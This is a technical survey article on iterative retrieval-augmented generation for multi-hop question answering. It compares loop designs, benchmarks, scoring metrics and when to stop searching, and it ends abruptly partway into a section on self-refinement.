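# Iterative retrieval and generation, and deciding when a language model should stop searching

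## What a retrieval-and-generation loop is

Iterative retrieval-augmented generation is a technique for answering questions with a large language model. The system searches a collection of documents, drafts an answer, uses the draft to decide what to search for next, and repeats. The technique developed from a simpler one that searches only once, and engineers use it when the facts needed for an answer are spread across several documents. Much of the practical difficulty is deciding when to stop. Stopping too early leaves the model without a fact it needs, while unnecessary rounds waste time and money and fill the prompt with text that can mislead the model.

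### Searching once

The information a language model stores in its parameters during training stops at some date, has gaps, and doesn't cover private files. When a model lacks a fact, it often makes one up in fluent prose. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant text from outside the model and gives it to the model to read before answering. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term.

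In the single-shot form, the user's question serves as the query. The retriever scores the passages in the collection against that query, and the system keeps the top few, commonly five or ten. The system adds those passages to the prompt alongside the question, and the model writes an answer. Lewis and colleagues searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which they cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Their model processed each passage separately and then combined the resulting probabilities, and they trained parts of the retriever and the model together. Most later systems leave the model unchanged and put all the retrieved passages into one prompt.

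Retrievers come in two main kinds. BM25, the standard word-matching method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn every passage into a vector (a list of numbers) ahead of time, does the same to the query when it arrives, and ranks passages by the inner product of their vectors with the query's. According to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), BM25 misses a passage that makes the same point in other words, but it is often the safer choice for names, identifiers and code, and many systems run both and merge the rankings. Both methods rank passages by how well they match the query, so a passage that the answer depends on but that doesn't resemble the query ends up far down the list.

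### Why one search can miss

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster. Searching with the question retrieves the coaster's Wikipedia article, which names the manufacturer, Mack Rides, but not the country of manufacture. The country, Germany, is in a different passage about Mack Rides.

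The second passage may not mention Lost Gravity, and the question doesn't mention Mack Rides, so the two have almost nothing in common. A dense retriever does not do much better than BM25 here, because the problem is more than a difference in wording, and nothing in the question points to this company over any other. Keeping fifty passages instead of five might include the right one by luck, but it would also bring in many passages about other roller coasters. The reliable fix is to read the first article, find the company's name, and search again using it.

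A question like this is called multi-hop because answering it takes several facts, and the system often has to find one before it can look up the next. Each fact is a hop, so the question about Lost Gravity has two hops.

The loop builds its second query from the model's own reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022) gets a model to write out intermediate reasoning steps before its final answer, typically by showing it a few worked examples. After reading the first article, a model reasoning this way will write something like "Mack Rides manufactured Lost Gravity", which is a far better query than the original question. Khot and colleagues use the latest sentence of reasoning as the next query. Iter-RetGen, from Shao, Gong and colleagues' *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation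 Synergy* (2023), uses the whole previous draft together with the question.

### Rounds, states and trajectories

A round is one retrieval followed by one generation. The question about Lost Gravity takes two rounds. In the first, the query is the question itself, the retriever returns the article on the coaster, and the model's draft mentions Mack Rides. In the second, the query includes "Mack Rides", the retriever returns the article on the company, and the new draft contains the answer, "Germany".

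Park, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Stop-RAG*, set this out formally, and their notation fits nearly every loop in the literature. Call the question $Q$. Round $k$ produces a query $q_k$, a set of passages $D_k$ and an intermediate answer $a_k$. After $t$ rounds the system is in the state

$$s_t = \{Q, q_1, D_1, a_1, \dots, q_t, D_t, a_t\},$$

which is everything it has in hand at that point. (Park and colleagues also include the correct answer in the state, because their training data contain it. A system in use has no such luxury.) The full record for one question, from the first query to the last draft, is the trajectory, and each state is the trajectory up to some point.

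The search budget $T$ is the largest number of rounds the designer allows. A stopping rule is any procedure that takes a state and returns either "stop and answer" or "search again". This definition is deliberately broad, so "always stop after two rounds" counts as a stopping rule even though it ignores everything in the state except the count. Khot and colleagues use a stopping rule that checks the draft and ends the loop when the model's reasoning contains the words "answer is". If those words never appear, the loop ends when it reaches the search budget of eight steps.

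Loops also differ in whether the designer or the language model controls them. In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides in advance how queries are written and when the loop ends, while in a search agent, a language model writes its own queries and chooses after each result whether to search again or answer. The same terms apply to both. For an agent, a round is one search call plus whatever the model writes after reading the result, and the stopping rule is the model's own choice to answer.

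### The test sets

Four collections of questions turn up again and again in this research, and their quirks affect what an experiment on stopping can show.

To build *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them for questions that need both. Many are bridge questions, such as "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", which require identifying Thom Yorke before looking for his birthday. Others are comparisons, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" A comparison names both of its subjects, so a single search has a fair chance of finding everything. Yang and colleagues checked 100 of their evaluation questions by hand and judged that 6 needed only one paragraph and 2 had no answer. The right number of search rounds therefore varies within the test set, even though it is usually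 described as two-hop.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, created the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, a structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Some questions are comparisons, some are chains ("Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?"), and some combine the two, as in "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?", which requires information from four paragraphs. In a small fourth group, the question doesn't mention the intermediate step. For example, answering "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" requires finding Lincoln's mother and then her father, unless an article states the fact directly.

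*MuSiQue* is the strictest of the four about requiring every hop. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) objected that models could answer many existing multi-hop questions by a shortcut. One HotpotQA question asks, in effect, for the famous satirical novel by the author of a certain book. Only one person in the supplied paragraphs is known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without finding out who wrote the book. To prevent this, they built questions by chaining single-hop ones. They then hid the earlier answer from a trained model and discarded chains whose later step it could still answer. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" passed this test and takes three steps: Belfast, Northern Ireland, pound sterling. They also released a version that pairs each question with a near-identical one whose supporting text they had removed. This version is useful for studying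 when to stop, because searching the supplied text can't help with the second question in each pair.

MuSiQue scores need careful reading because many experiments, including those of Shao and colleagues, use only its two-hop questions. *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023) does the same, on the ground that many of the longer questions are unnatural and hard even for people to follow. *ConRAG* (2026) counts 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions among the 2,417 answerable ones in the validation set. Dropping the longer questions therefore removes about half the set, the half where stopping early does the most damage.

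Bamboogle is a small, handwritten set of 125 questions. According to *ParallelSearch* (2025), its annotators read random Wikipedia articles and wrote questions that combined two unrelated facts about each article's topic, such as "When did the first prime minister of the Russian Empire come into office?" They kept only questions that a Google search could not answer directly. Each question is worth 0.8 percentage points, so a two-point gap between methods is a difference of only two or three questions.

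| Test set | Questions | Facts to find | Paragraphs supplied with each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 112,779 | 2 | 10 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 192,606 | 2 or 4 | 10 |
| MuSiQue | about 25,000 | 2 to 4 | 20 |
| Bamboogle | 125 | 2 | none |

The last column causes a good deal of confusion. Three of these sets come with a small closed pool of paragraphs for each question. In HotpotQA's version, two paragraphs hold the needed facts and eight are distractors, passages that look relevant but don't help and may mislead. The distractors closely resemble the question because Yang and colleagues found them by searching Wikipedia with it. A system working from this pool hardly needs a stopping rule, because it could read all ten paragraphs. HotpotQA's other setting supplies no paragraphs and makes the system search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of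 them. There the system has to decide when to stop, and if it hasn't found a fact, it can't determine whether a better query would find it or whether the collection doesn't contain it.

Many experiments fall in between. For 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, both Khot and colleagues and Park and colleagues pooled the paragraphs supplied with all the questions into one searchable collection. It is much smaller than Wikipedia and contains the passages needed for every answerable question. Shao and colleagues searched full copies of Wikipedia from 2017, 2018 or 2021, depending on the test set. Scores from different collections aren't comparable, even when the questions are the same.

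### Scoring an answer

The two usual scores for short answers come from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension test. Both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the".

Exact match (EM) gives 1 if the answer agrees completely with a reference answer and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "pound sterling", then "the pound sterling" scores 1 and "British pound sterling" scores 0.

F1 gives credit for overlapping words. Let $P$ be the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Then

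$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the answer is "monsoon trough". Both of the answer's words appear in the reference, so $P = 1$. The reference has four words without "the", and the answer contains two of them, so $R = 0.5$. F1 is therefore about 0.67, while EM is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the best score counts.

EM and F1 both measure correctness imperfectly. EM marks a correct answer wrong if it contains an extra word. F1 lowers the score of such an answer and also gives partial credit to wrong ones. If the reference is "7 October 1968", the wrong date "8 October 1968" earns 0.67. Some researchers therefore add a looser check. Park and colleagues also report whether the reference appears anywhere in the output, and Shao and colleagues had a language model judge whether the output implies the reference. All of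 these scores depend only on the final answer, so a system gets the same score for the same answer whether it took one round or five. Anyone comparing stopping rules has to count the searches separately.

### Two ways to stop badly

Over-search is searching when the retrieved evidence or the model's own knowledge already gives the right answer. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for retrieving what the model already knows. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unnecessary searches, where the model could have answered from memory, from redundant searches, which come after the system has already collected sufficient evidence, meaning retrieved text that contains everything needed to answer.

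Under-search means answering before finding the needed evidence. For example, a loop that stops after one round on the Lost Gravity question could wrongly answer "the Netherlands", because the first article places the coaster in a Dutch amusement park.

Over-search uses more computation and makes the user wait longer, since every extra round adds another retrieval and another pass through the model, usually with a longer prompt. It can also reduce accuracy, because each search may bring in distractors and the model can replace a correct answer from an earlier round with a wrong one. Under-search uses little computation but gives the user a wrong or invented answer. It is also harder to notice, because wasted searches show up in the logs and the bill, whereas a guess can look exactly like an answer supported by evidence.

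Both faults depend on the model as well as the question. The first search is needed only if the model doesn't remember who built Lost Gravity. Tang, Yang and colleagues point out that during training, a model can become able to answer from memory questions that once required a search. A single trajectory can also contain both faults, if the model searches for something it knew and guesses at something it didn't.

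After each round, the loop must either answer from its current state or choose a query and run another search. It makes this choice without access to the correct answer or the results of the next search.

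## Running Iter-RetGen and choosing among loop designs

Iter-RetGen needs a question $Q$, a retriever, a language model $M$ and a number of rounds $T$. The designer picks $T$ before the loop starts. Each round goes as follows.

1. Join the previous draft to the question and use the combined text as the query. The first round has no draft yet, so its query is the question alone.
2. Retrieve the five passages that match the query best.
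3. Put those passages and the question into a prompt, and have the model write out its reasoning and an answer. This text is the new draft.

After round $T$, the system returns the last draft. In the notation introduced above for states, Shao and colleagues define a round as

$$a_t = M\big(\text{prompt}(D_t, Q)\big), \qquad 1 \le t \le T,$$

where $D_t$ holds the five passages that the retriever returns for the query $a_{t-1} \,\|\, Q$, and $\|$ stands for joining two pieces of text.

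Apart from a few worked examples, the prompt contains only the question and this round's passages. The model doesn't see its earlier drafts or the passages from earlier rounds, so a draft can affect the next answer only by changing which passages are retrieved. This keeps the model from copying a mistake in an earlier draft, but it also loses a fact from round one unless the retriever finds the passage again. Passages that resemble the question will usually return because every query includes the question, but they may not. Shao and colleagues leave the option of adding earlier drafts to the prompt for future work.

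The loop can also get stuck. Shao and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, so the same prompt should give the same output. If one round retrieves the same five passages in the same order as the round before, the draft will not change, the next query will not change either, and every later round repeats the same work. The algorithm doesn't check for this and runs on until round $T$. (Some later methods do treat a repeated answer as a signal to stop.)

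A draft answer can be a useful search query even if it is wrong, because passages tend to be worded more like answers than like questions. Tang and colleagues describe HyDE, a related single-search method that for this reason has a model invent a hypothetical answer and searches with that. Iter-RetGen has a further advantage after round one, because the model writes its draft after reading real passages and can include names from them.

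### A worked example

One HotpotQA question is how many seats are in the home arena of the Lewiston Maineiacs, a junior ice hockey team in Lewiston, Maine.

In round one, the retriever returns the team's article, which names the arena as the Androscoggin Bank Colisée. It also returns an article on the Bangor Auditorium, another arena in Maine, which has 5,948 seats. The model's draft names the right arena but answers with the Bangor Auditorium's seat count.

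In round two, the query includes the words "Androscoggin Bank Colisée". The retriever returns the arena's own article, which lists the capacity as 4,000, with 3,677 seated. The model answers again from the new passages and correctly gives 3,677.

The first draft was wrong but still made a good query, because it contained the name missing from the question. The same thing happens with the question "Can you get Raclette in YMCA headquarters city?" The first draft places the headquarters in Paris, describes raclette as a traditional Swiss dish of melted cheese, and concludes that you are unlikely to find it there. Searching with that draft retrieves the article on raclette, which describes the dish as also popular in France, and the second draft changes the answer to yes.

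### Results over seven rounds

Shao and colleagues ran the loop for seven rounds with text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI that is now several generations old. They put three worked examples in the prompt and used Contriever, a dense retriever. They tested on 500 questions from each large test set and all of Bamboogle. Accuracy below is the share of answers that a language model judged correct, and answer recall is the share of questions for which the retrieved passages mention the answer.

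| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 65.5 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 73.4 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 72.9 |
| HotpotQA, answer recall | 49.5 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| MuSiQue (two-hop), accuracy | 38.1 | 41.0 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 39.6 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| MuSiQue (two-hop), answer recall | 18.6 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 33.7 | 32.7 | 33.5 | 32.9 |

On HotpotQA, the second round adds 5.7 points of accuracy, or about 28 questions. Five more rounds add at most another 2.2 points, and rounds four to seven differ by only about three questions, which is too few to be meaningful. Answer recall rises by 16.6 points in round two and then barely changes. Even after seven rounds, the passages for about a third of the questions don't contain the answer.

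On MuSiQue, recall rose by 13.7 points in round two, but accuracy rose by only 2.9 and then fluctuated with no trend. This model often failed to answer correctly even when the retrieved text contained the answer. On Bamboogle, the best of the seven rounds scored 60.8, only one question better than chain-of-thought prompting without retrieval, which scored 60.0.

These scores are dated, and a current model would do better from the start. The pattern of one useful extra round and then a plateau may well carry over, but it is partly due to the questions, most of which need two facts and therefore benefit from a second search. The experiment doesn't show when answers to four-hop questions stop improving. Shao and colleagues repeated the first two rounds with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and found gains of similar size. On HotpotQA, the 70-billion-parameter version rose from 64.4 to 67.8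 and the 13-billion one from 53.8 to 57.8.

The choice of score also matters. Shao and colleagues hand-checked 80 answers on which exact match and the judging model disagreed. The judging model was right on 97.5% of them, and in nearly all of those cases exact match had rejected a correct answer, such as "Netherlands" where the reference was "Dutch".

### Where it fails

Shao and colleagues also read 20 random HotpotQA questions on which the two-round version was marked wrong. Five of the answers were actually right. In two cases the model had all the evidence but reasoned badly. The remaining 13 were retrieval failures. In ten of those, a completely wrong first draft led the second search to the wrong passages. In the other three, the draft was partly right but the second search didn't find the missing information.

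So ten of the 15 real failures began with a bad first draft. Twenty questions is a small sample, but the result fits how the loop works. Tang and colleagues point out that, for generated queries in general, the retriever will match the generated text whether or not the collection supports it. A draft that names the wrong company retrieves articles about that company, and the model then writes its next answer from them. Extra rounds do little for such a question, which may partly explain why recall levels off so early.

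### Changing the retriever or the prompt

If a first draft helps the search so much, the retriever might learn to do without it. Shao and colleagues tried this with distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. The teacher is a re-ranker, a slower model that reads a query and a passage together and usually judges relevance better than a retriever does. The re-ranker sees the question and the first draft, while the retriever sees only the question. Training then minimises

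$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\phi(\cdot \mid a_1, Q)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid Q)\big),$$

where $P_\phi$ and $P_\theta$ are the probabilities that the re-ranker and the retriever assign to the candidate passages, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. Only the part of the retriever that encodes queries changes, so the vectors already computed for the passages remain valid. Training took 9,000 questions and no labelled answers.

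On HotpotQA, training the retriever raised two-round accuracy from 71.2 to 75.7. Most of that gain came from the re-ranker alone, since a version trained without the drafts reached 75.2. The drafts mattered more on Feverous, a fact-checking benchmark, where one round with the trained retriever scored 70.7, compared with 67.3 when the re-ranker had no drafts. That one round also beat two rounds with the original retriever, which scored 68.8. On HotpotQA, one round with the trained retriever scored 67.7, below the 71.2 for two rounds without training.

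Feng, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-Generation Synergy Augmented Large Language Models*, tested the option that Shao and colleagues had left open. Their system, ITRG, has the model write a short document about the question in each round and answers from that document. The "refresh" version leaves the earlier document out of the prompt, as Iter-RetGen does. The "refine" version includes it, along with only the passages that the previous round had not retrieved. If there are no new passages, "refine" keeps the document as it is. Further rounds would then change nothing, so a designer could safely end the loop there.

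With LLaMA 33B and five rounds, refresh scored higher than refine on HotpotQA (33.4 exact match against 30.6, with five worked examples in the prompt), 2WikiMultihopQA (38.6 against 37.0) and Natural Questions (38.0 against 34.8). Refine scored higher on TriviaQA (80.6 against 79.4), which, like Natural Questions, is mostly single-hop. Feng and colleagues suggest that leaving out the old text avoids carrying its errors forward. The scores give this some support, but with 500 questions per set, some of the gaps are small.

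### Five other designs

The main alternatives differ from Iter-RetGen in what sets off a search, what the query contains, and what ends the loop.

**Self-Ask**, a prompting method that Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the model break the question into smaller ones. Asked when the father of John V, Prince of Anhalt-Zerbst died, the model first writes a follow-up question, "Who is the father of John V, Prince Of Anhalt-Zerbst?" Each follow-up triggers a search and serves as the query. The model uses the retrieved passages to write an intermediate answer (Ernest I, Prince of Anhalt-Dessau), then writes another follow-up about when Ernest died. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another follow-up. Shao and colleagues also capped their version at five searches.

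**ReAct** (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an early search agent, gives the model more freedom by letting it decide when to search, what name to search for and when to stop. The model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. It can search for a Wikipedia page and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence on the page containing a given string, or finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues limited it to seven steps on HotpotQA because more steps didn't help. Among trajectories that ended in a correct answer, fewer than 1% took all seven.

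With Google's PaLM-540B, ReAct scored 27.4 exact match on HotpotQA, slightly below the 29.4 of chain-of-thought prompting without search. Yao and colleagues read 50 of ReAct's failures and attributed 47% to reasoning errors, including a frequent pattern in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23%, the search returned nothing useful, and the model had trouble recovering. The best result on HotpotQA, 35.1, came from running ReAct first and, if it ran out of steps without answering, using the most common answer among 21 sampled chains of reasoning.

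**IRCoT** comes from Trivedi and colleagues' *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2022), the source of the Lost Gravity example. It searches with each new sentence of reasoning, whether or not more information is needed, and stops at the words "answer is" or after eight steps. Unlike Iter-RetGen, it keeps the passages from earlier steps, up to a total of 15. The reasoning is used only to collect passages. The model then answers from scratch in a separate prompt containing all of them, which worked better than taking the answer from the reasoning.

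Compared with a single search, IRCoT with GPT-3 raised recall of the needed paragraphs by 11.3 points on HotpotQA, 22.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 12.5 on MuSiQue. Answer F1 rose by 7.1, 13.2 and 7.1 points respectively. Even a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 using IRCoT outscored GPT-3, which is 58 times larger, when GPT-3 searched only once.

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced **FLARE**, which searches only when the model seems unsure. The model first drafts its next sentence without searching. If any token (a word or piece of a word) in the draft has a probability below a threshold, the system searches and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. Otherwise, the model keeps the draft. This repeats until the answer is complete.

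FLARE is designed to keep a draft's errors out of the search query. Suppose the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching with that sentence may retrieve passages about the wrong university. FLARE either masks the low-probability words before searching or has a model turn them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" Masking raised exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA from 48.8 to 51.0. Both methods depend on the model assigning low probability to its mistakes, so they don't catch confident errors.

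Jiang and colleagues also compared using the upcoming sentence as the search query with using the previous one, which is IRCoT's approach. The upcoming sentence scored 48.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA and the previous sentence 39.0, no better than a single search. This seems to conflict with the large gain that Trivedi and colleagues found for IRCoT on the same test set. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues' own version of the previous-sentence method discarded earlier passages at each step, as FLARE does, while IRCoT keeps them. They also searched all of Wikipedia instead of a small pool. If IRCoT's gain comes from accumulating passages, a system that copies only its queries won't reproduce it.

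**CoRAG** is a trained model, while the other designs rely on prompting. In *Chain-of-Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with datasets that give only the final answer to each question. For each question, they had a language model generate several chains of sub-questions and sub-answers, with a search for each sub-question. A chain ended when a sub-answer matched the correct answer or the chain reached a set length. They kept the chain that made the correct answer most probable and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write such chains.

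To run CoRAG, the designer sets a chain length $L$. The model writes a sub-question based on the earlier sub-questions and sub-answers, the system searches with it, and this repeats $L$ times before the model gives its final answer. Using six steps instead of one raised exact match from 18.6 to 27.7 on MuSiQue and from 56.5 to 70.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA, with diminishing gains from further steps. A variant of CoRAG learns when to stop by predicting "Yes" or "No" after each search to indicate whether it has enough information, and "Yes" ends the chain. On MuSiQue, this variant used fewer tokens but lost some accuracy.

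Wang and colleagues list Iter-RetGen as a baseline, but its scores match those Shao and colleagues published for round seven. Those scores come from an older model, a different retriever and, for MuSiQue, only two-hop questions, so the table doesn't show how the two loops compare under the same conditions.

| Design | What triggers a search | What becomes the query | What ends the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
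| Iter-RetGen | The start of a round | The previous draft and the question | A fixed number of rounds |
| Self-Ask | The model writes a follow-up question | The follow-up question | The model writes a final answer, or the cap |
| ReAct | The model writes a search action | The name in that action | The model's finish action, or the step limit |
| IRCoT | Each new sentence of reasoning | That sentence | The words "answer is", or eight steps |
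| FLARE | A low-probability token in the drafted next sentence | The sentence with doubtful words masked, or a question about them | The end of the answer |
| CoRAG | The start of a step | A sub-question from the trained model | A fixed chain length, or a learned "Yes" |

### Accuracy and cost against Self-Ask

Shao and colleagues ran Self-Ask with the same model and retriever as Iter-RetGen, so theirs is one of the cleaner comparisons between designs. Two rounds of Iter-RetGen always use two language model calls and ten passages, while the number of calls and passages Self-Ask uses depends on how many follow-up questions the model writes.

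| Test set | Accuracy, Self-Ask | Accuracy, Iter-RetGen (two rounds) | Model calls, Self-Ask | Passages, Self-Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.8 | 71.2 | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 55.9 | 58.1 | 3.2 | 15.9 |
| MuSiQue (two-hop) | 42.9 | 41.0 | 3.0 | 14.8 |
| Bamboogle | 54.8 | 59.2 | 3.0 | 14.9 |
| Feverous | 70.7 | 68.8 | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| StrategyQA | 70.2 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.1 |

Iter-RetGen scores higher on four datasets and lower on two, and it uses about a third fewer calls and passages on most of them. The number of calls is only a rough measure of computation, because an Iter-RetGen call generates a full chain of reasoning, while a Self-Ask call may generate only a short answer and the next question. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the single model they used may not have suited every prompting style equally.

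Iter-RetGen's advantage over Self-Ask comes mainly from questions the model could already answer by reasoning without retrieval. Shao and colleagues scored these questions separately from the rest. On HotpotQA, Iter-RetGen got 88.0% of them right and Self-Ask 77.5%, but on the questions the model couldn't answer alone, the gap was small (54.4% against 52.0%). On 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, Self-Ask did better on the questions the model couldn't answer alone (46.2% against 42.0%, and 32.6% against 30.7%).

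Much of Iter-RetGen's lead over Self-Ask on HotpotQA therefore comes from making fewer mistakes on questions the model could already answer without searching. Shao and colleagues suspect that Self-Ask does worse on these because of its rigid format, in which one poor follow-up question or intermediate answer can spoil the later steps, and the model never considers all the passages together. On questions that did need a search, searching with narrow follow-up questions worked about as well as searching with whole drafts, and sometimes better.

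### Staged retrieval against all the evidence at once

These comparisons don't show whether a loop helps only by finding more of the right passages. If it does, a perfect single search would make loops unnecessary. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing models given exactly the right passages with models that had to find them in a loop.

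The study tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, with and without extended reasoning, on ChemKGMultiHopQA, a set of 1,186 chemistry questions that take one to four hops. Each model answered the questions from memory, then with all the needed paragraphs supplied together, and then with a retrieval loop. The loop always began with a search on the question itself. After reading ten passages, the model wrote a partial answer and chose whether to write a new query or finish, with at most five searches in total. At each step, its prompt held the ten newest passages and up to two of the best from each earlier step.

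Average accuracy was 37.2% when models answered from memory, 69.1% when they were given all the right paragraphs, and 80.9% when they used the loop. Every model did better with the loop than with the right paragraphs, by margins from 2.7 points (Mistral Large) to 25.6 (GPT-4o). The number of questions that no model could answer fell from 356 from memory to 73 with the right paragraphs and 21 with the loop.

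The headline result is surprising, but most of it can be explained by how much the model wrote. Given all the paragraphs, GPT-4o answered in about ten tokens with no reasoning, whereas in the loop it wrote about 449 tokens of queries and partial answers. Astaraki and colleagues therefore added a condition in which three of the models received all the right paragraphs and were told to reason step by step.

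| Model | All paragraphs at once | At once, with step-by-step reasoning | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 |

Asking for reasoning closed roughly four fifths of the gap. The loop still scores three or four points higher, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning it uses fewer output tokens (715 against 910), so longer output can't explain the rest. Astaraki and colleagues credit the staging, since the model deals with a small amount of evidence at a time. That may be right, but too much text is unlikely to have been the problem, because the paragraphs needed for a four-hop question total only about 750 tokens and the loop's prompts were far longer. The loop may also have found helpful passages beyond the ones the question-writers used. The experiment doesn't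 separate these explanations.

The loop also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Mistral Large answered 13.8% of the questions only with the loop, but it missed about 11% that it had answered correctly when given the right paragraphs, so its net gain was small. On average, models missed 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory once they started searching.

Astaraki and colleagues then sorted the loop's failures, mostly on questions that the model couldn't answer from memory:

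- **Missing evidence.** Accuracy was 77.9% when the searches touched on every hop and 49.2% when they missed at least one.
- **Following a distractor.** Sometimes the loop fixed on a chemically similar but wrong compound and kept searching for it. This happened in 11% to 24% of questions, depending on the model, and accuracy in those runs was 30.9%, against 84.8% otherwise.
- **Failing to use the evidence.** In 87.3% of wrong answers, the correct answer had appeared somewhere in the retrieved text.
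- **Stopping at the wrong time.** Accuracy was 61.5% when the model stopped too early and 73.2% when it went on after it had enough, close to the 74.2% for well-timed stops.

These figures are correlations. Questions with more hops are harder, and models are also more likely to stop too soon on them, so early stopping may not cause the whole 13-point difference. In this experiment, though, over-search mainly wasted tokens, while under-search was associated with wrong answers. Several older models, including GPT-4o, ran four or five searches on many questions regardless of the number of hops. Newer models often answered after one or two searches, and GPT-5 in particular tended to stop early on three- and four-hop questions.

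The third item in the list seems at odds with the 2023 HotpotQA failures, which usually came from bad retrieval and rarely from bad reasoning. The two studies use different counting methods. Astaraki and colleagues include any wrong answer for which the right one had appeared in a retrieved passage, even if the loop had missed an earlier hop and the model had no way to recognise the answer. Their corpus also contains many near-identical compound names. A builder should check the logs for both retrieval and reasoning failures before deciding whether to spend money on the retriever or the model.

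### Which design for which task

Two rounds of Iter-RetGen are a sensible default for two-hop questions with short answers. The method needs no training or access to token probabilities, and the number of searches and model calls is known in advance. If the first drafts are often wrong, it is better to improve the first search or remove doubtful words from the draft before the next search than to add more rounds.

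Longer chains probably call for a method other than Iter-RetGen, which has to fit every needed fact into one set of five passages retrieved with one query. That gets harder with each hop. IRCoT keeps its passages, and Self-Ask and CoRAG keep their intermediate answers, so they don't have to find everything again at the end. None of these methods is reliable yet. According to *DeFT-RAG* (2026), iterative methods retrieve the full chain of evidence for only 19% to 41% of three-hop questions. One weak point is the step where the model puts the newly found name into the next sub-question. If it inserts the wrong name or leaves a placeholder, the search fails. *DeFT-RAG* stores answered sub-questions and reuses them for later questions, which is worth considering where many users ask about the same documents.

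CoRAG suits an organisation that has at least several thousand questions with known answers and can afford to train a model. Wang and colleagues trained their multi-hop version on 125,000 questions. Training can also make ReAct effective on small models. Yao and colleagues found that ReAct was the weakest of four methods when they prompted the smaller versions of PaLM, but the best after they trained those models on 3,000 successful trajectories.

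For long answers, checking each sentence, as FLARE does, makes more sense than redrafting the entire text. Shao and colleagues concede that long-form writing would probably benefit from finer-grained retrieval than theirs. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Jiang and colleagues found no further gain once FLARE ran searches for more than about 60% of the sentences it wrote, and on StrategyQA accuracy fell once that share passed 50%. FLARE requires a model that exposes its token probabilities, and each interruption of the writing to run a search adds overhead. FLARE also brought no significant gain on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that need in-depth answers.

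ReAct suits tasks where the kind of search needed can't be known in advance, such as those that mix searching with looking things up inside a page. It needs a step limit and some check for repeated actions. Search-R1 and similar systems use reinforcement learning to train a model to work this way.

A loop is hard to justify when most questions need only one fact. Wang and colleagues found that extra steps brought only marginal gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where the first search usually finds the answer. Most real systems receive several kinds of questions, however, so a fixed number of rounds will be too many for some questions and too few for others.

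## Revising with new evidence or by self-criticism

A loop can also use its extra rounds for self-refinement, in which the model criticises its own answer and rewrites it without searching for new evidence. This is easy to add to any system because it needs no document collection, but it fixes different mistakes from those a second search fixes. On factual questions, it often fails to improve the answers or makes them worse.

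### The Self-Refine algorithm

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the standard version. A single model does all the work, using three prompts.

1. **Generate.** The model writes a first draft $y_0$ for the task $x$.
2. **Criticise.** The model reads the task and its draft and writes feedback. Worked examples in the prompt steer it towards naming a particular fault and proposing a concrete change.
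3. **Test the stop condition.** The loop ends if it has run for a set number of rounds or if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score.
4. **Rewrite.** Otherwise, the model writes a new draft and the loop returns to step 2.

Steps 2 and 4 are

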